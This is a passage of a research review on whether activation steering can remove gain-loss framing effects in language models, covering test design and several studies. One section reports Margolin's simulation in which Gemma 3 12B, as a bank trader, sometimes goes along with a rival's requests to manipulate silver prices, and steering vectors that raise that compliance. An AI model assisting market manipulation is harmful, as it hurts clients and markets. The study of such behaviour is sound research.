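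Some problems should have a clearly better option whatever one's attitude to risk. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, asked Gemma 2 9B to choose between two projects with identical risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. They increased the model's risk aversion either with an instruction in the prompt or by amplifying a "caution" feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. The model chose the better project however strongly they amplified the feature, within the range they tried, but switched to the worse one when the instruction became strong enough.

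Because the two projects carried equal risk, that test wouldn't detect a model that avoids every gamble. A framing test should also include some gambles that are better than the sure option in every outcome, such as keeping either $2,500 or $8,400 instead of $2,100, and some that are worse in every outcome, such as keeping either $0 or $2,000. A preference about risk can't explain rejecting the better gamble or accepting the worse one.

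Researchers should add several random comparison vectors at the same layer and tokens, since a single one may favour the gamble by chance. Kocielnik and colleagues used eight per model. For projection, the matching control removes a random direction, with the common value chosen to produce an equally large average change. In *CBMAS*, Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) also included a vector at right angles to the one under study, but they tested only GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019.

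Researchers should both add and subtract the frame direction. If uniform steering works as the linear model predicts, adding and subtracting will move the risk level in opposite directions without changing the log-odds gap. If both move choices the same way, the cause is more likely a general disturbance. In Walsh and Barkett's experiment, the average wager rose by about 7 Swiss francs when they steered towards "realised" outcomes and by about 12 when they steered equally far towards "paper" outcomes.

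Results from a single steering strength or layer can also be misleading. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) steered one model's numerical choices with the difference between its activations for pleasure and pain. The effect was modest and mostly appeared at high strengths, and at one layer its sign reversed. Plotting the log-odds gap and the risk level against steering strength would show such patterns.

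Finally, the model must still be able to answer. Researchers should record how much probability remains on the two answer letters, because the ratio between two tiny probabilities is weak evidence of what the model would write. Walsh and Barkett asked for exactly two whole numbers. At one steering strength, 106 of 216 responses to prompts written by one model broke that format, compared with 46 of 216 for prompts written by another. Tests of arithmetic, general knowledge and the prediction of ordinary text would show whether steering also damages other abilities.

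### Reading the results

The table shows how the measures could combine, and the most likely explanation for each pattern.

| Log-odds gap | Risk level | Other results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero on most problems | Close to the neutral version | Real gains and losses still lead to different choices | Consistency restored without a new attitude to risk |
| Unchanged | Much lower or higher | Agreement rises, and a risk direction has the same effects | A shift in willingness to gamble |
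| Near zero | Far from the neutral version | Indifference points meet at an extreme amount | Consistency with a new attitude to risk |
| Smaller | Closer to 50% | Indifference points remain as far apart in dollars | A less decisive model |
| Near zero on average | Little change | Large positive and negative gaps on single problems | Errors that cancel |
| Near zero | Any | Real gains and losses no longer lead to different choices | Loss of information about outcomes |
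| Unchanged | Falls when the gamble is option B, rises when it is option A | Little change when averaged over both orders | A preference for a letter |
| Smaller | Any | Random vectors have a similar effect | A general disturbance |

Several explanations can apply at once. A projection might bring the choices in most gain-loss pairs together, leave large gaps in medical problems and make the model too cautious everywhere. The results should therefore include each scenario as well as the averages.

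### Side effects outside gambling

Uniform subtraction would affect every prompt, including requests that have nothing to do with risk. When Zhu and colleagues used their preference vector to make Gemma more risk-seeking, one completion described stealing a cable television connection as "slightly more minor" than some other thefts. A vector built from choices between small sums of money may also have softened a moral judgement, though a single completion could be due to chance.

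Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured such side effects in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B across 67 behaviours, ranging from showing initiative to explaining code and detecting harmful intent. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept the vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour, which left 47 to 52 per model. They applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, and another language model scored the responses on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a four-point scale.

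Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 for each vector. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. In a small control test, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the side effects. A shift toward more elaborate or more terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation. A framing test that scores only the letters A and B would not detect this shift.

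Cosine similarity predicted these side effects poorly, explaining at most 23% of their variation. One reason is that side effects often depend on which of two behaviours is steered, whereas cosine similarity is symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A frame direction could therefore change risk-taking or caution in medical advice even if it were orthogonal to the vectors for those behaviours.

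Ong and colleagues could predict some side effects without steering the model. They used ordinary text to estimate how a change at one layer affects a later layer, then compared the result with a classifier for each behaviour. Among the 10% of effects they predicted to be largest, they got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, against 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The size of an effect depended mostly on which behaviour they measured. Researchers could use these forecasts to decide what to check first, but they would still have to run the steered model. They would also need to check the scores, because the judge model's rankings met the study's standard for agreement with a human rater on only four of the 15 behaviours compared.

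## Experiments that add or subtract a frame or bias direction

The fifth premise is that the wording of a problem changes the model's choice through the frame direction. A direction is decodable if a researcher can tell which wording the model has read from an activation's position along it. It is causally effective if moving the activation along it changes what the model chooses. A direction can be decodable without being effective, just as a fuel gauge shows how much petrol is left, but pushing its needle doesn't change how far the car will go. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* makes the same distinction between information that is available in the activations and information that the model uses.

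A direct test would build a frame direction from equivalent gain and loss versions of risky choices, add it to and subtract it from the model's activations, and measure choices on new problems. Searches of preprints and the wider web turned up no such study. Chandramouli and Gernand gave models risky choices in both frames, as did Imperatrice and colleagues, but both studies recorded only the answers and probabilities. Zhang and colleagues changed the prompts, not the activations. The test is feasible because the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B, which had frame gaps of 79 and 69 points, are public.

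Six related experiments offer indirect evidence by testing whether a model's choice depends on some direction related to frames or biases, as the fifth premise requires. They don't show that subtracting this direction would close the frame gap, because doing so may shift the choices in both frames equally.

### A loss direction with the opposite effect

The closest of the six is Margolin's *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a working manuscript still in progress in November 2026. It gave Google's Gemma 3 12B the role of a silver trader at Deutsche Bank in a simulation based on a real antitrust case. In a series of dated chats, a trader at UBS, another bank, asks the model to help push the silver price to levels that would trigger clients' stop-loss orders. Each run, or episode, contains six such requests. The model counts as going along with a request if it trades in the direction the UBS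 trader wants.

UBS's messages came in five versions. The neutral version of the first request is "Can you help me push silver down?" The loss version adds "If it stays up here, we're both underwater", and the gain version adds "If it drops, we both come out ahead". The blame version also makes the model responsible for the loss, and the credit version makes it responsible for the gain. Over ten episodes per version, the model went along with 5% of neutral requests, 10% of gain requests, 18% of credit requests, 25% of loss requests and 33% of blame requests.

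Margolin then built a loss direction at layer 12 of 48 by taking the activation after a loss request and subtracting the activation after a neutral request at the same point in the conversation. He predicted in advance that adding this direction would make the model more likely to go along, and that subtracting it from loss-worded episodes would make the model less likely to. He measured this by the model's probability of placing an order in UBS's direction.

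Both effects were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Compared with random directions, adding the loss direction lowered the probability of going along by 6.4 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 9.2 points.

This result counts against the fifth premise more than no effect would have. When the rest of the conversation was neutral, rewording only the latest request as a loss raised the probability of compliance by 11 points. If the wording had acted through this direction, adding the direction should have raised the probability too. The activations at layer 12 may hold only part of what the loss message contributes. Later layers can still attend to the message's tokens, so the direction may have captured a side effect of the wording, such as a representation of trouble that makes refusal more likely.

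The size of the layer-12 direction's effect is also uncertain, because Margolin reports it only relative to random directions, which may have shifted the probability themselves. In a separate sweep across layers, random vectors moved the same probability by up to 20 points. In another test, at layer 18, a vector derived from documents about loss raised the probability by 9.6 points compared with no intervention but by 17.5 points compared with random vectors, so the random vectors must have lowered it by about 8 points.

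A direction built from the model's own decisions worked better. At layer 24, Margolin subtracted the activations of agents that refused from those of agents that went along. Compared with random directions, adding this direction raised the probability of going along by 14.0 points, and subtracting it from loss-worded episodes lowered the probability by 6.0. However, the comparison was uneven because one of the activation's 3,840 dimensions was far larger than the others and, in half the tests, made up most of the direction. Random vectors of the same length therefore changed the other dimensions about three times as much.

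Margolin later removed that dimension and steered the model towards refusing. On one trading day, the share of requests the model complied with fell from 39% to 29%, compared with 38% under steering in a random direction. On another day, it fell from 51% to 45%, compared with 49% under random steering.

This decision direction resembles the risk directions that Zhu and colleagues built from a model's choices. It makes one action more or less likely, but this doesn't show that the frame acts through it. Features found by sparse autoencoders suggest that the frame and the decision are largely separate. At layer 12, some features distinguished loss requests from gain requests, but none distinguished agents that complied from agents that refused. From layer 24 onward, 17 to 24 features per layer distinguished compliance from refusal, and most of these were not framing features.

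### The frame in the earlier conversation

The loss direction was derived from a single message, but most of the framing effect came from the conversation before it. Margolin restarted episodes from saved points and varied the latest request and the earlier conversation separately, without steering. The table shows the average probability of going along with the request.

| Earlier conversation | Latest request | Probability of going along |
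|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 18.3% |
| Neutral | Gain | 24.6% |
| Neutral | Loss | 29.7% |
| Gain | Neutral | 41.1% |
| Loss | Neutral | 43.5% |
| Gain | Gain | 40.5% |
| Loss | Loss | 46.0% |

Loss wording added 11 points when it appeared only in the latest request, 25 when it appeared only in the earlier conversation, and 28 when it appeared in both. A vector that perfectly reproduced the effect of the wording in the latest request would therefore account for less than half of the 28 points.

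The table also shows that little of the effect depends on whether the wording describes a gain or a loss. Either wording in the earlier conversation raised the probability by more than 20 points, and the two differed by at most 6 points in any comparison. Most of the effect may come from something the framed messages share, such as giving the model a reason to cooperate. A direction that contrasts loss with neutral wording includes that shared part, whereas one that contrasts loss with gain would mostly cancel it.

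Part of the influence of the earlier conversation came from the model's own replies. When Margolin replaced all of them with scripted replies that agreed with UBS, the probability of going along rose by 14.6 points. He also measured the average change in activations that these replacements caused and added it as a single vector. This moved the probability by at most 0.7 points, no more than a random vector did. The replies affected the decision as text that the model could reread.

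The frame remained decodable after the model had mostly stopped agreeing to requests. Nearly all the agreements occurred in January, but on 5 August, the last trading day, loss-worded episodes were still further along the layer-12 direction than neutral ones. The gap was 0.45, compared with 0.64 at the first request. Every episode had the same requests in the same order, so the model may have agreed less often because the later requests were harder to accept. Even so, a classifier using that direction in August would have detected the frame without being able to predict much about what the model would do.

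One exploratory result is more favourable to steering. Margolin took the change in activations caused by a blame message and added it at layer 16 while the model read neutral words. For the January requests, this raised the probability of going along from 36% to 50%, while the blame message itself raised it to 48%. This suggests that a frame's immediate effect can sometimes be reproduced by changing activations at one layer. However, Margolin chose the layer after trying 20. When he added the vector throughout whole episodes, the model went along with 13% of requests, compared with 5% without it and 33% with the blame wording. With five episodes per condition, the difference between 13% and 5% could easily be due to chance.

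### Several directions called "loss"

Loss messages from different sources produced different directions. In some episodes, the model's managers sent a memo reporting a $4 million loss. At layer 12, the direction from this memo had a cosine similarity of 0.59 with the direction from UBS's loss messages. That is fairly close, since two estimates of the UBS direction from different halves of the episodes had a similarity of 0.80. By layer 47, the similarity between the memo and UBS directions was −0.52.

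The two kinds of message also affected behaviour differently. The management memo made the model trade about 19 times as much before the first chat of the day, but didn't make it more likely to go along with UBS. Two directions can therefore be similar in an early layer and still accompany different behaviour. The memo also differed from UBS's messages in content, because it reported a real loss.

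Margolin obtained a third kind of loss direction from documents filled with phrases such as "We lost everything". He made matching documents for gain, blame and credit, and subtracted a neutral document's activations from those of each document. The loss direction's cosine similarity with the UBS direction was between 0.01 and 0.05 from layer 6 to layer 47.

In one test, Margolin added each of these document vectors at layer 22 while UBS made a single direct request to sell through a client's stop-loss. The model sold in 9 of 10 replies with the loss vector and in all 10 with the gain vector, compared with 1 of 10 with no vector and none with a random one. If the choice depended on a single axis from loss to gain, the two vectors should have pushed it in opposite directions. They may instead have shared something about emotional language.

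The effect of the loss vector reversed when Margolin applied it for whole episodes. The model then refused all 30 requests in words and complied in its trades only twice. With the gain vector, it complied with 10 of 30 requests, compared with 4 of 30 when he added nothing. The initial responses may have contributed to the reversal, because each refusal became part of the text the model read later. But the single request came from one saved conversation, so a difference between the conversations could also explain the reversal.

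A final test shows why researchers shouldn't use a classifier to check whether steering worked. Margolin trained a classifier to predict from the activations whether the model would go along. When he added any of the four document vectors, it correctly predicted that the model would sell. He then added a second vector to push the model towards refusing, and the classifier no longer predicted a sale in any of the four cases. But the model still sold in 94% of replies with the loss vector and 96% with the blame vector. Likewise, if a classifier can't detect a frame after researchers subtract its direction, that doesn't show that the model's choice no longer depends on the frame.

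None of these experiments directly tests whether subtracting a frame direction makes choices independent of description. UBS's loss message adds information, because a trader who learns that both banks will lose money has a new reason to act. The gain and loss versions aren't equivalent either, since one describes what happens if the price falls and the other what happens if it doesn't. The outcome measured is compliance with a request to manipulate a market, not a choice between a gamble and a sure option. The framing effect may also be specific to Gemma. In a smaller version of the experiment, Mistral's Ministral 3 14B complied with 27% of neutral requests and 23% of loss requests.

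### A decodable direction that did not move wagers

Walsh and Barkett used an outcome closer to risk-taking. Their direction contrasted realised gains and losses with unrealised, or paper, ones. People often take more risk to recover a paper loss but less once the loss is realised, so this contrast could plausibly affect how much a model wagers.

They built the direction from activations at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The realised version was further along it than the paper version in 91% of 756 held-out pairs, and in 93% of 28 pairs written by a different model. The separation was weaker in prompts that asked for a wager or investment decision, which were the prompts where the direction had to affect a decision. For those prompts, the figure fell to 81% and the average separation was only a third as large.

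Walsh and Barkett added the direction at the last token of 648 prompts that asked for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5. This barely changed the model's answers. At the two highest steering strengths, the average wager rose by 15 and 13 francs, and the average risk rating fell by less than 0.1. Subtracting the direction also raised the average wager slightly.

Walsh and Barkett think the direction represents whether an outcome is settled but doesn't feed into the process that produces the number. They argue that weak steering can't explain the result, because steering in opposite directions should still have had opposite effects. This argument isn't decisive, since steering too weak to affect the number would leave only noise in both directions.

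The size of the push is better evidence. The strongest push was 150 units, and realised and paper versions of the decision prompts were 137 units apart on average. If steering strength and separation were measured on the same scale, the push was about as large as the natural difference. But it changed the activations at only one token in one layer, so later layers could still get the original description from the other tokens.

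There may also have been no consistent effect for the direction to represent. Across 25 models, prompts describing larger realised losses led to higher wagers than prompts describing smaller ones, the reverse of the pattern in people. These results combine many models, so they are weak evidence about Gemma 3 4B in particular. A direct test of framing should first establish that the steered model chooses differently under gain and loss frames, then test whether the direction contributes to that difference.

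### Random directions that reduced bias too

The most encouraging headline result comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, who subtracted bias directions from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They studied four families of bias:

- Judgment biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. This family covers 30 types of bias, including the framing effect.
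- Information-processing biases, such as preferring whichever of two answers comes first.
- Social biases, such as relying on a stereotype when the facts don't settle a question.
- Response biases, such as favouring the first option in an opinion survey.

Huang and colleagues first tried to find the directions using classifiers that distinguished prompts designed to trigger a bias from control prompts, which began with an instruction to think carefully and rely on objective facts. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate even at layer 0, where the model has done almost no processing. At the best layer, accuracy was perfect for all 30 types of judgment bias, although these biases have little in common. Huang and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had detected the instruction instead of the bias.

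They then added instructions of equal length to both prompts. One instruction encouraged the model to trust a mental shortcut, for example by saying that such shortcuts usually give reasonable answers. The other warned that such shortcuts can lead to errors. Average accuracy was still about 98%. This design removes the most obvious clue, but the instructions still differ in wording and advice, so the resulting direction may represent advice about a bias more than the bias itself.

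Huang and colleagues subtracted the same multiple of this direction at every token, which is the method proposed for framing. At the best settings, this reduced the bias score by 26% to 32%. But when they compared this direction with random ones at a fixed strength of 1.5, the random ones did nearly as well. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of direction reduced the share of biased answers.

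| Family | Llama, learned | Llama, random | Qwen, learned | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 12.1 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Information processing | 11.6 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Social | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Response | 13.0 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 12.2 |

None of the eight differences between the learned directions and random vectors was statistically significant. Huang and colleagues report that the learned directions had a consistent advantage, 1.6% overall, but random vectors did slightly better in three of the eight comparisons. Vectors at right angles to the learned directions and directions learned for a different family of bias also did about as well as the learned directions. The simplest explanation, which Huang and colleagues also consider, is that any large enough disturbance reduces these scores.

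The scoring method counts a judgment as biased if the model's answer differs between the versions with and without the trigger, so a model that gives the same poor answer to both counts as unbiased. In a preliminary test with ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, steering at a strength of 0.5 reduced accuracy from 100% to 6.7%, and a strength of 1 or more reduced it to zero. Some of the apparent reduction in bias at higher strengths may therefore occur because the model can no longer answer properly.

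The evidence that steering preserved Llama's abilities comes from a strength of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. At that strength, Llama's average score on 25 benchmarks changed by less than one point. The settings that reduced bias by 26% to 32% used strengths of 1.6 to 3.0 for Llama. When Huang and colleagues steered Qwen against judgment biases at a strength of 2.2, its average benchmark score fell by 19 points.

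None of this measures gain-loss framing separately, because the steering results combine all 30 judgment biases.

Steering against social bias has had more uneven results. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues built eight vectors for biases such as those about age, gender and race. Tuning the vectors on one dataset improved performance by an average of 12.8% on that dataset, 8.3% on a second and 1% on a third. The vectors outperformed prompting, but the smaller gains on the other datasets show that an effect may not transfer well to new problems. Avoiding a stereotype is also a different task from giving the same answer to two equivalent gambles.

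### Directions from responses, and models that reason first

Two more experiments found partial effects. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) worded the same concern in several ways, such as a user saying they feel unsettled or a note about a patient who feels that way. Across seven small open models, the wording affected how readily the model speculated about the person's mental state.

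Bedoui and colleagues built their steering vectors by contrasting cautious responses with more speculative ones, rather than by contrasting different wordings. Subtracting the vectors made several models less speculative at moderate strengths, but part of the effect disappeared at higher strengths. They tested 50 prompts per model and reported no comparison with random vectors. They measured how often the steered models speculated overall, so the results don't show whether steering made answers to different wordings more similar. The equivalent in risky choice would be making a model gamble less without measuring the frame gap.

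Much of the signal their classifiers found in the activations may, here too, have come from particular words. A program that used only the words and word pairs in the prompt predicted the type of response with an accuracy of 0.89 to 0.94. Classifiers that used the activations reached 0.73 to 0.83 on a wording they had not been trained on, though these figures may not be strictly comparable.

Steering may also work less well when a model reasons before it answers. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a related model trained to reproduce the step-by-step answers of a larger reasoning model. Their questions covered 11 kinds of bias, including framing, and each had an answer that a biased model would choose. They steered the models on three kinds of bias to which the models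 were vulnerable.

In the ordinary Llama model, changing the steering strength from −5 to +5 steadily reduced the share of tempting answers from 69% to 31%, and every response remained coherent. In the reasoning model, the share varied by only 5 points across all steering strengths at layer 31, with no steady trend, even though a classifier could detect the bias distinction in both models' activations.

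Liu and Sreedhar took the direction from the model's activations before it began to write and used that fixed vector throughout. A reasoning model then produces many tokens, and its answer can depend more on that text than on its initial activations. The text may also outweigh the effect of a fixed vector, as in Margolin's long conversations. Liu and Sreedhar present the result as a failure of one method and don't rule out vectors that change during reasoning, edits at several layers or nonlinear methods.

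### Possible reasons for the failures

Model size alone is a weak explanation. Walsh and Barkett used a 4-billion-parameter model and Margolin used a 12-billion-parameter one, but the control results in *CogBias* come from models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models might represent gain and loss frames more cleanly, but these experiments provide no evidence that they do.

The effect of steering depends on the layer. Margolin's loss direction backfired at layer 12, while his blame direction worked briefly at layer 16. His document vectors raised the probability of going along by more than 20 points at layers 14 and 22, but by less than 6 from layer 30 onward. At layer 14, though, the answers the model produced barely changed. Classification accuracy doesn't reliably show which layer is best to steer. In *CogBias*, classifiers usually worked best around layer 40, while steering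 had its strongest effects between layers 0 and 15.

Walsh and Barkett tested only layer 18, so a different layer might give a different result. Liu and Sreedhar tried four layers in the reasoning model, including the one where classification worked best, and found no consistent effect. Trying more layers also makes a false positive more likely, especially when random vectors can shift probabilities by 20 points.

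The choice of contrast could explain more of the failures, because none of the directions came from comparing equivalent descriptions of the same gamble. Some contrasts changed the person's circumstances, some added information, and others compared instructions or responses. The results therefore don't rule out that a frame direction built from equivalent descriptions would work.

These experiments suggest a difficulty for subtracting a frame direction. In Margolin's experiment, the direction built from decisions had the intended effect, but the one built from wording didn't. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar difference between risk directions built from choices and those built from descriptions of a risk-taking person. Directions closer to the decision may steer better because they contain the upcoming answer, which a frame direction should exclude. Removing the answer from a direction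 may leave it accurate but too weak to close the gap between choices under the gain and loss frames.

A distributed effect is the best-supported explanation for Margolin's results, since the earlier conversation and the model's own replies both influenced the decision. It would matter less in a single prompt with no earlier conversation, such as the $8,400 account problem. Even there, an edit at the last token may leave most of the frame intact, and a reasoning model could repeat the words "kept" and "lost" after the edit.

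Another problem with a fixed vector is that the framing effect can change sign between scenarios. Loss wording made Jev more likely to gamble in the original disease problem but less likely to in the edited one. A vector that makes gambling less likely when subtracted from the loss version would narrow the gap between frames in the original problem and widen it in the edited one.

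## Experiments that project out, condition on or swap frame states

Some operations adapt to the prompt, unlike subtracting a fixed vector. Projection removes more from an activation that lies further along a direction. In conditional steering, the prompt determines whether the vector is added or subtracted. A swap copies in the activation from the same problem in another wording. The experiments below cover all three operations, but none uses gain and loss descriptions of the same gamble.

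### Three kinds of rewording in FRAGILE

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built a benchmark called FRAGILE from 24,070 decisions, each with two options. The decisions concern moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and people with conflicting obligations. Language models reworded them in three ways:

- Value framing retells the scenario so that one value, such as security or independence, stands out.
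- Temporal framing describes one option by its effects over the coming days and the other by its effects over months or years.
- Vividness framing turns one option into a scene. "Censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

Each framed version favours the option the model originally rejected, either by giving that option the short-term or vivid description or by stressing a value that supports it. The flip rate is the share of decisions where the model's answer changes under the framed version, with each answer taken as the majority of ten samples. Any change of wording can alter some answers, so Hwang and colleagues also measured flips under ordinary paraphrases, shown here in brackets.

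| Model | Value framing | Temporal framing | Vividness framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% (18.0%) | 30.2% (23.3%) | 17.4% (18.5%) |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3% (21.4%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 8.6% (11.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% (21.5%) | 37.9% (19.8%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Value framing changed answers roughly twice as often as a paraphrase did. Temporal framing changed them at a rate 7 to 18 points above the paraphrase rate, and vividness changed no more answers than a paraphrase did.

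The rewordings are meant to preserve the facts, and a language model judge rated them between 4.4 and 4.9 out of 5 on this, but some of the published examples change more than emphasis. In one, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". In another, a community's "immediate needs" become its "enduring needs". In triage, words such as "right now" may indicate which patient is more urgent, which could be why temporal framing flipped 78.8% of Llama's triage decisions but only 11.5% of its decisions in moral dilemmas. Some flips may therefore be sensible responses to new information.

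### How VALIGN works

Hwang and colleagues propose a remedy called VALIGN, which combines an instruction with two changes to the activations. It has three stages:

1. Find a value direction. The researchers ask the model what criteria or values it uses to make decisions. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's text, tells it to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and rely on its core values. They take the activation at the last token, remove variation due to style and scale the result to length one. This gives the value direction w.

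2. Find the framing directions. For short-term, long-term, vivid and plain versions, they subtract the activation for the original wording from the activation for the new one. A principal component analysis then finds the four directions, v₁ to v₄, along which these differences vary most. Value framing plays no part in this stage.

3. Intervene. The same system prompt goes before every input. At one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, VALIGN adds a multiple of w to the last token's activation and then removes the components along the four framing directions:

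h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σᵢ (h*·vᵢ)vᵢ

The second formula is plain projection with a common value of zero, applied to four directions instead of one. With the full method, the overall flip rate fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen.

Principal components can capture effects that averaging would cancel. For example, showing the options in both orders largely removes a bias towards the letter "A" from the mean difference, but principal component analysis captures variation regardless of its sign and could select that bias as one of its main directions. VALIGN takes its activations just before a one-letter answer, so the projection may remove part of the model's choice between letters along with the frame.

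Adapting the method to gain and loss wording would raise another problem, because standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average of the data. When the data are differences between loss and gain prompts, that average is the frame direction, so the analysis could miss it.

### What the projection contributed

Hwang and colleagues tested VALIGN in Llama with one part removed at a time. In a separate experiment, they used only a system prompt about values, which may not exactly match the wording of VALIGN's. The table combines the flip rates from both experiments.

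| Parts in use | Value framing | Temporal framing | Vividness framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| System prompt | 32.7% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| System prompt and value vector | 11.9% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| System prompt and projection | 28.7% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| Value vector and projection | 23.7% | 39.0% | 31.1% |
| All three | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.4% |

Without the projection, flips under temporal framing rose to 45.6%, compared with 30.2% in the untreated model. This is weaker evidence for projection than it seems, because the system prompt alone had lowered the rate to 21.2%. Adding the value vector apparently raised the rate, and the projection reversed that increase. Since the projection comes after the addition, it removes any part of the value vector that lies along the four framing directions.

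It is fairer to judge the projection by comparing the system prompt alone with the prompt and projection together. Under temporal framing, adding the projection reduced the flip rate from 21.2% to 12.5%. This is the most encouraging result here for removing framing directions, though the comparison is approximate because the two prompts may differ. Under vividness framing, the rate rose slightly, from 10.8% to 13.2%.

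The activation changes did not work well without the prompt. With the value vector and projection combined, temporal and vividness flips were more common than in the untreated model. Hwang and colleagues did not test the projection alone, and that test would have been closest to the proposal for gain and loss frames.

The prompt alone lowered the overall flip rate to 20.8% in Llama, 21.0% in Mistral and 22.0% in Qwen. These drops were about half of VALIGN's total reduction in Llama, a quarter in Mistral and more than nine-tenths in Qwen. So in Qwen, the prompt did almost as well as the full method without needing access to the activations.

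### Fewer flips or a stronger default

The flip rate has the same weakness as the agreement rate discussed earlier, because a model that always chose "A" would never flip. Hwang and colleagues don't report how often each option was chosen, so their results can't separate greater consistency from a shift towards one option. Several of their other figures suggest that VALIGN both made choices more consistent and shifted them towards one option.

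They also measured how far each rewording moved the model's probabilities, adding up the changes for the two options, so a move from 60% to 50% for one option counts as 0.2. In Llama, VALIGN cut flips under temporal framing by more than half, but the average movement fell only from 0.283 to 0.263. The wording still shifted the probabilities almost as much, but the shifts reversed the choice less often. For example, a shift of 14 points reverses a choice that starts at 60%, but not one that starts at 70%. VALIGN did better on value framing, where flips fell and the average movement also dropped, from 0.399 to 0.206.

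The same mismatch is larger in Llama-3.1-70B. VALIGN reduced the model's overall flip rate from 86.1% to 38.2%, but the average movement under temporal framing doubled, from 0.416 to 0.849.

VALIGN also lowered Llama's temporal flip rate to 13.3%, below the 23.3% that paraphrases caused in the untreated model. An intervention that removed only the frame should leave the flip rate near the paraphrase rate. VALIGN probably made the model less responsive to rewording in general. Its choices could now depend more on the content of the problem, or more on a default option. Measuring paraphrase flips and option shares with VALIGN on would help tell these apart.

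The accuracy results also call for caution. On the framed role conflicts, VALIGN lowered Llama's accuracy by 5 to 14 points and Mistral's by up to 19, but raised Qwen's by up to 17. On triage questions, Llama with VALIGN scored exactly 50.0% under both temporal and vividness framing. A model that always gave the same letter would also score 50% if every question appeared in both orders. Other explanations are possible, and the untreated model was already close to 50% under temporal framing, but the score is another reason to check the option shares.

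### The comparison with contrastive steering

Hwang and colleagues report that contrastive steering increased framing sensitivity. With steering, Mistral gave the same answer across framings, with little change in its probabilities, in 48.0% of decisions, down from 65.4%. VALIGN raised the share to 75.0%.

This is weak evidence about subtracting a frame direction, because Hwang and colleagues don't explain in the paper or its appendix which prompts they used to build the contrastive vector. One table caption expands the method's abbreviation, CAA, as "Concept Activation Vectors", which is a different technique. For the method, they cite a study of logical reasoning whose vector contrasted correct answers with incorrect ones. If they used a similar contrast, they didn't test a vector built from the two wordings.

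The results for the other baselines are also hard to interpret. Instructing the models to evaluate the options objectively raised the overall flip rate to 51–53% in all three. Two random answers to a question with two options would differ half the time, so these rates look more like guessing than a stronger framing effect. Hwang and colleagues note that such prompts also shifted the answers to the original wording. They don't say whether they compared the treated model's answers with the untreated model's. If they did, any general change in behaviour would count as a flip.

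Adding random noise to the activations increased overall flips in every model, but under temporal framing it lowered Qwen's flips from 37.9% to 26.7%. VALIGN lowered them further, to 19.5%, but part of such a reduction can come from disturbing the model, as the random vectors in *CogBias* also suggested. The right control for VALIGN's projection would be to remove four random directions, but Hwang and colleagues report no such test.

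### Steering according to a predicted answer

The study of logical reasoning shows more clearly why a fixed vector can fall short. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the content effect, a tendency to accept an argument because its content is believable. They gave models syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. A syllogism can be valid even if it sounds absurd, such as "All apples are vegetation, and all vegetation is an institution, so some apples are institutions."

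One experiment used a vector equal to the average activation for arguments the model judged correctly minus the average for those it judged incorrectly. The vector was applied at fixed strengths from −3 to +3 in eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best strength raised accuracy from 58% to 74% and reduced the content effect from 44 points to 6. The content effect is based on differences in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments and between valid and invalid ones. But in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, the best strength was zero when the prompt included no examples.

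Adding the vector generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments, while subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. So although Valentino and colleagues built the vector from correct and incorrect judgments, it mostly pushed the model towards answering "invalid" or "valid". Uniform subtraction causes a similar general shift towards or away from gambling in the linear model. Such a shift can help a model that gives one answer too often, but it can't correct errors in both directions.

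They solved this by choosing the sign separately for each argument. In the simpler version, called CAST, they compared the new argument's activation with the average activations for valid and invalid arguments. In K-CAST, they found the most similar examples in the training set and took a majority vote among them on whether the new argument was valid. If the prediction was "valid", they subtracted the vector; otherwise, they added it.

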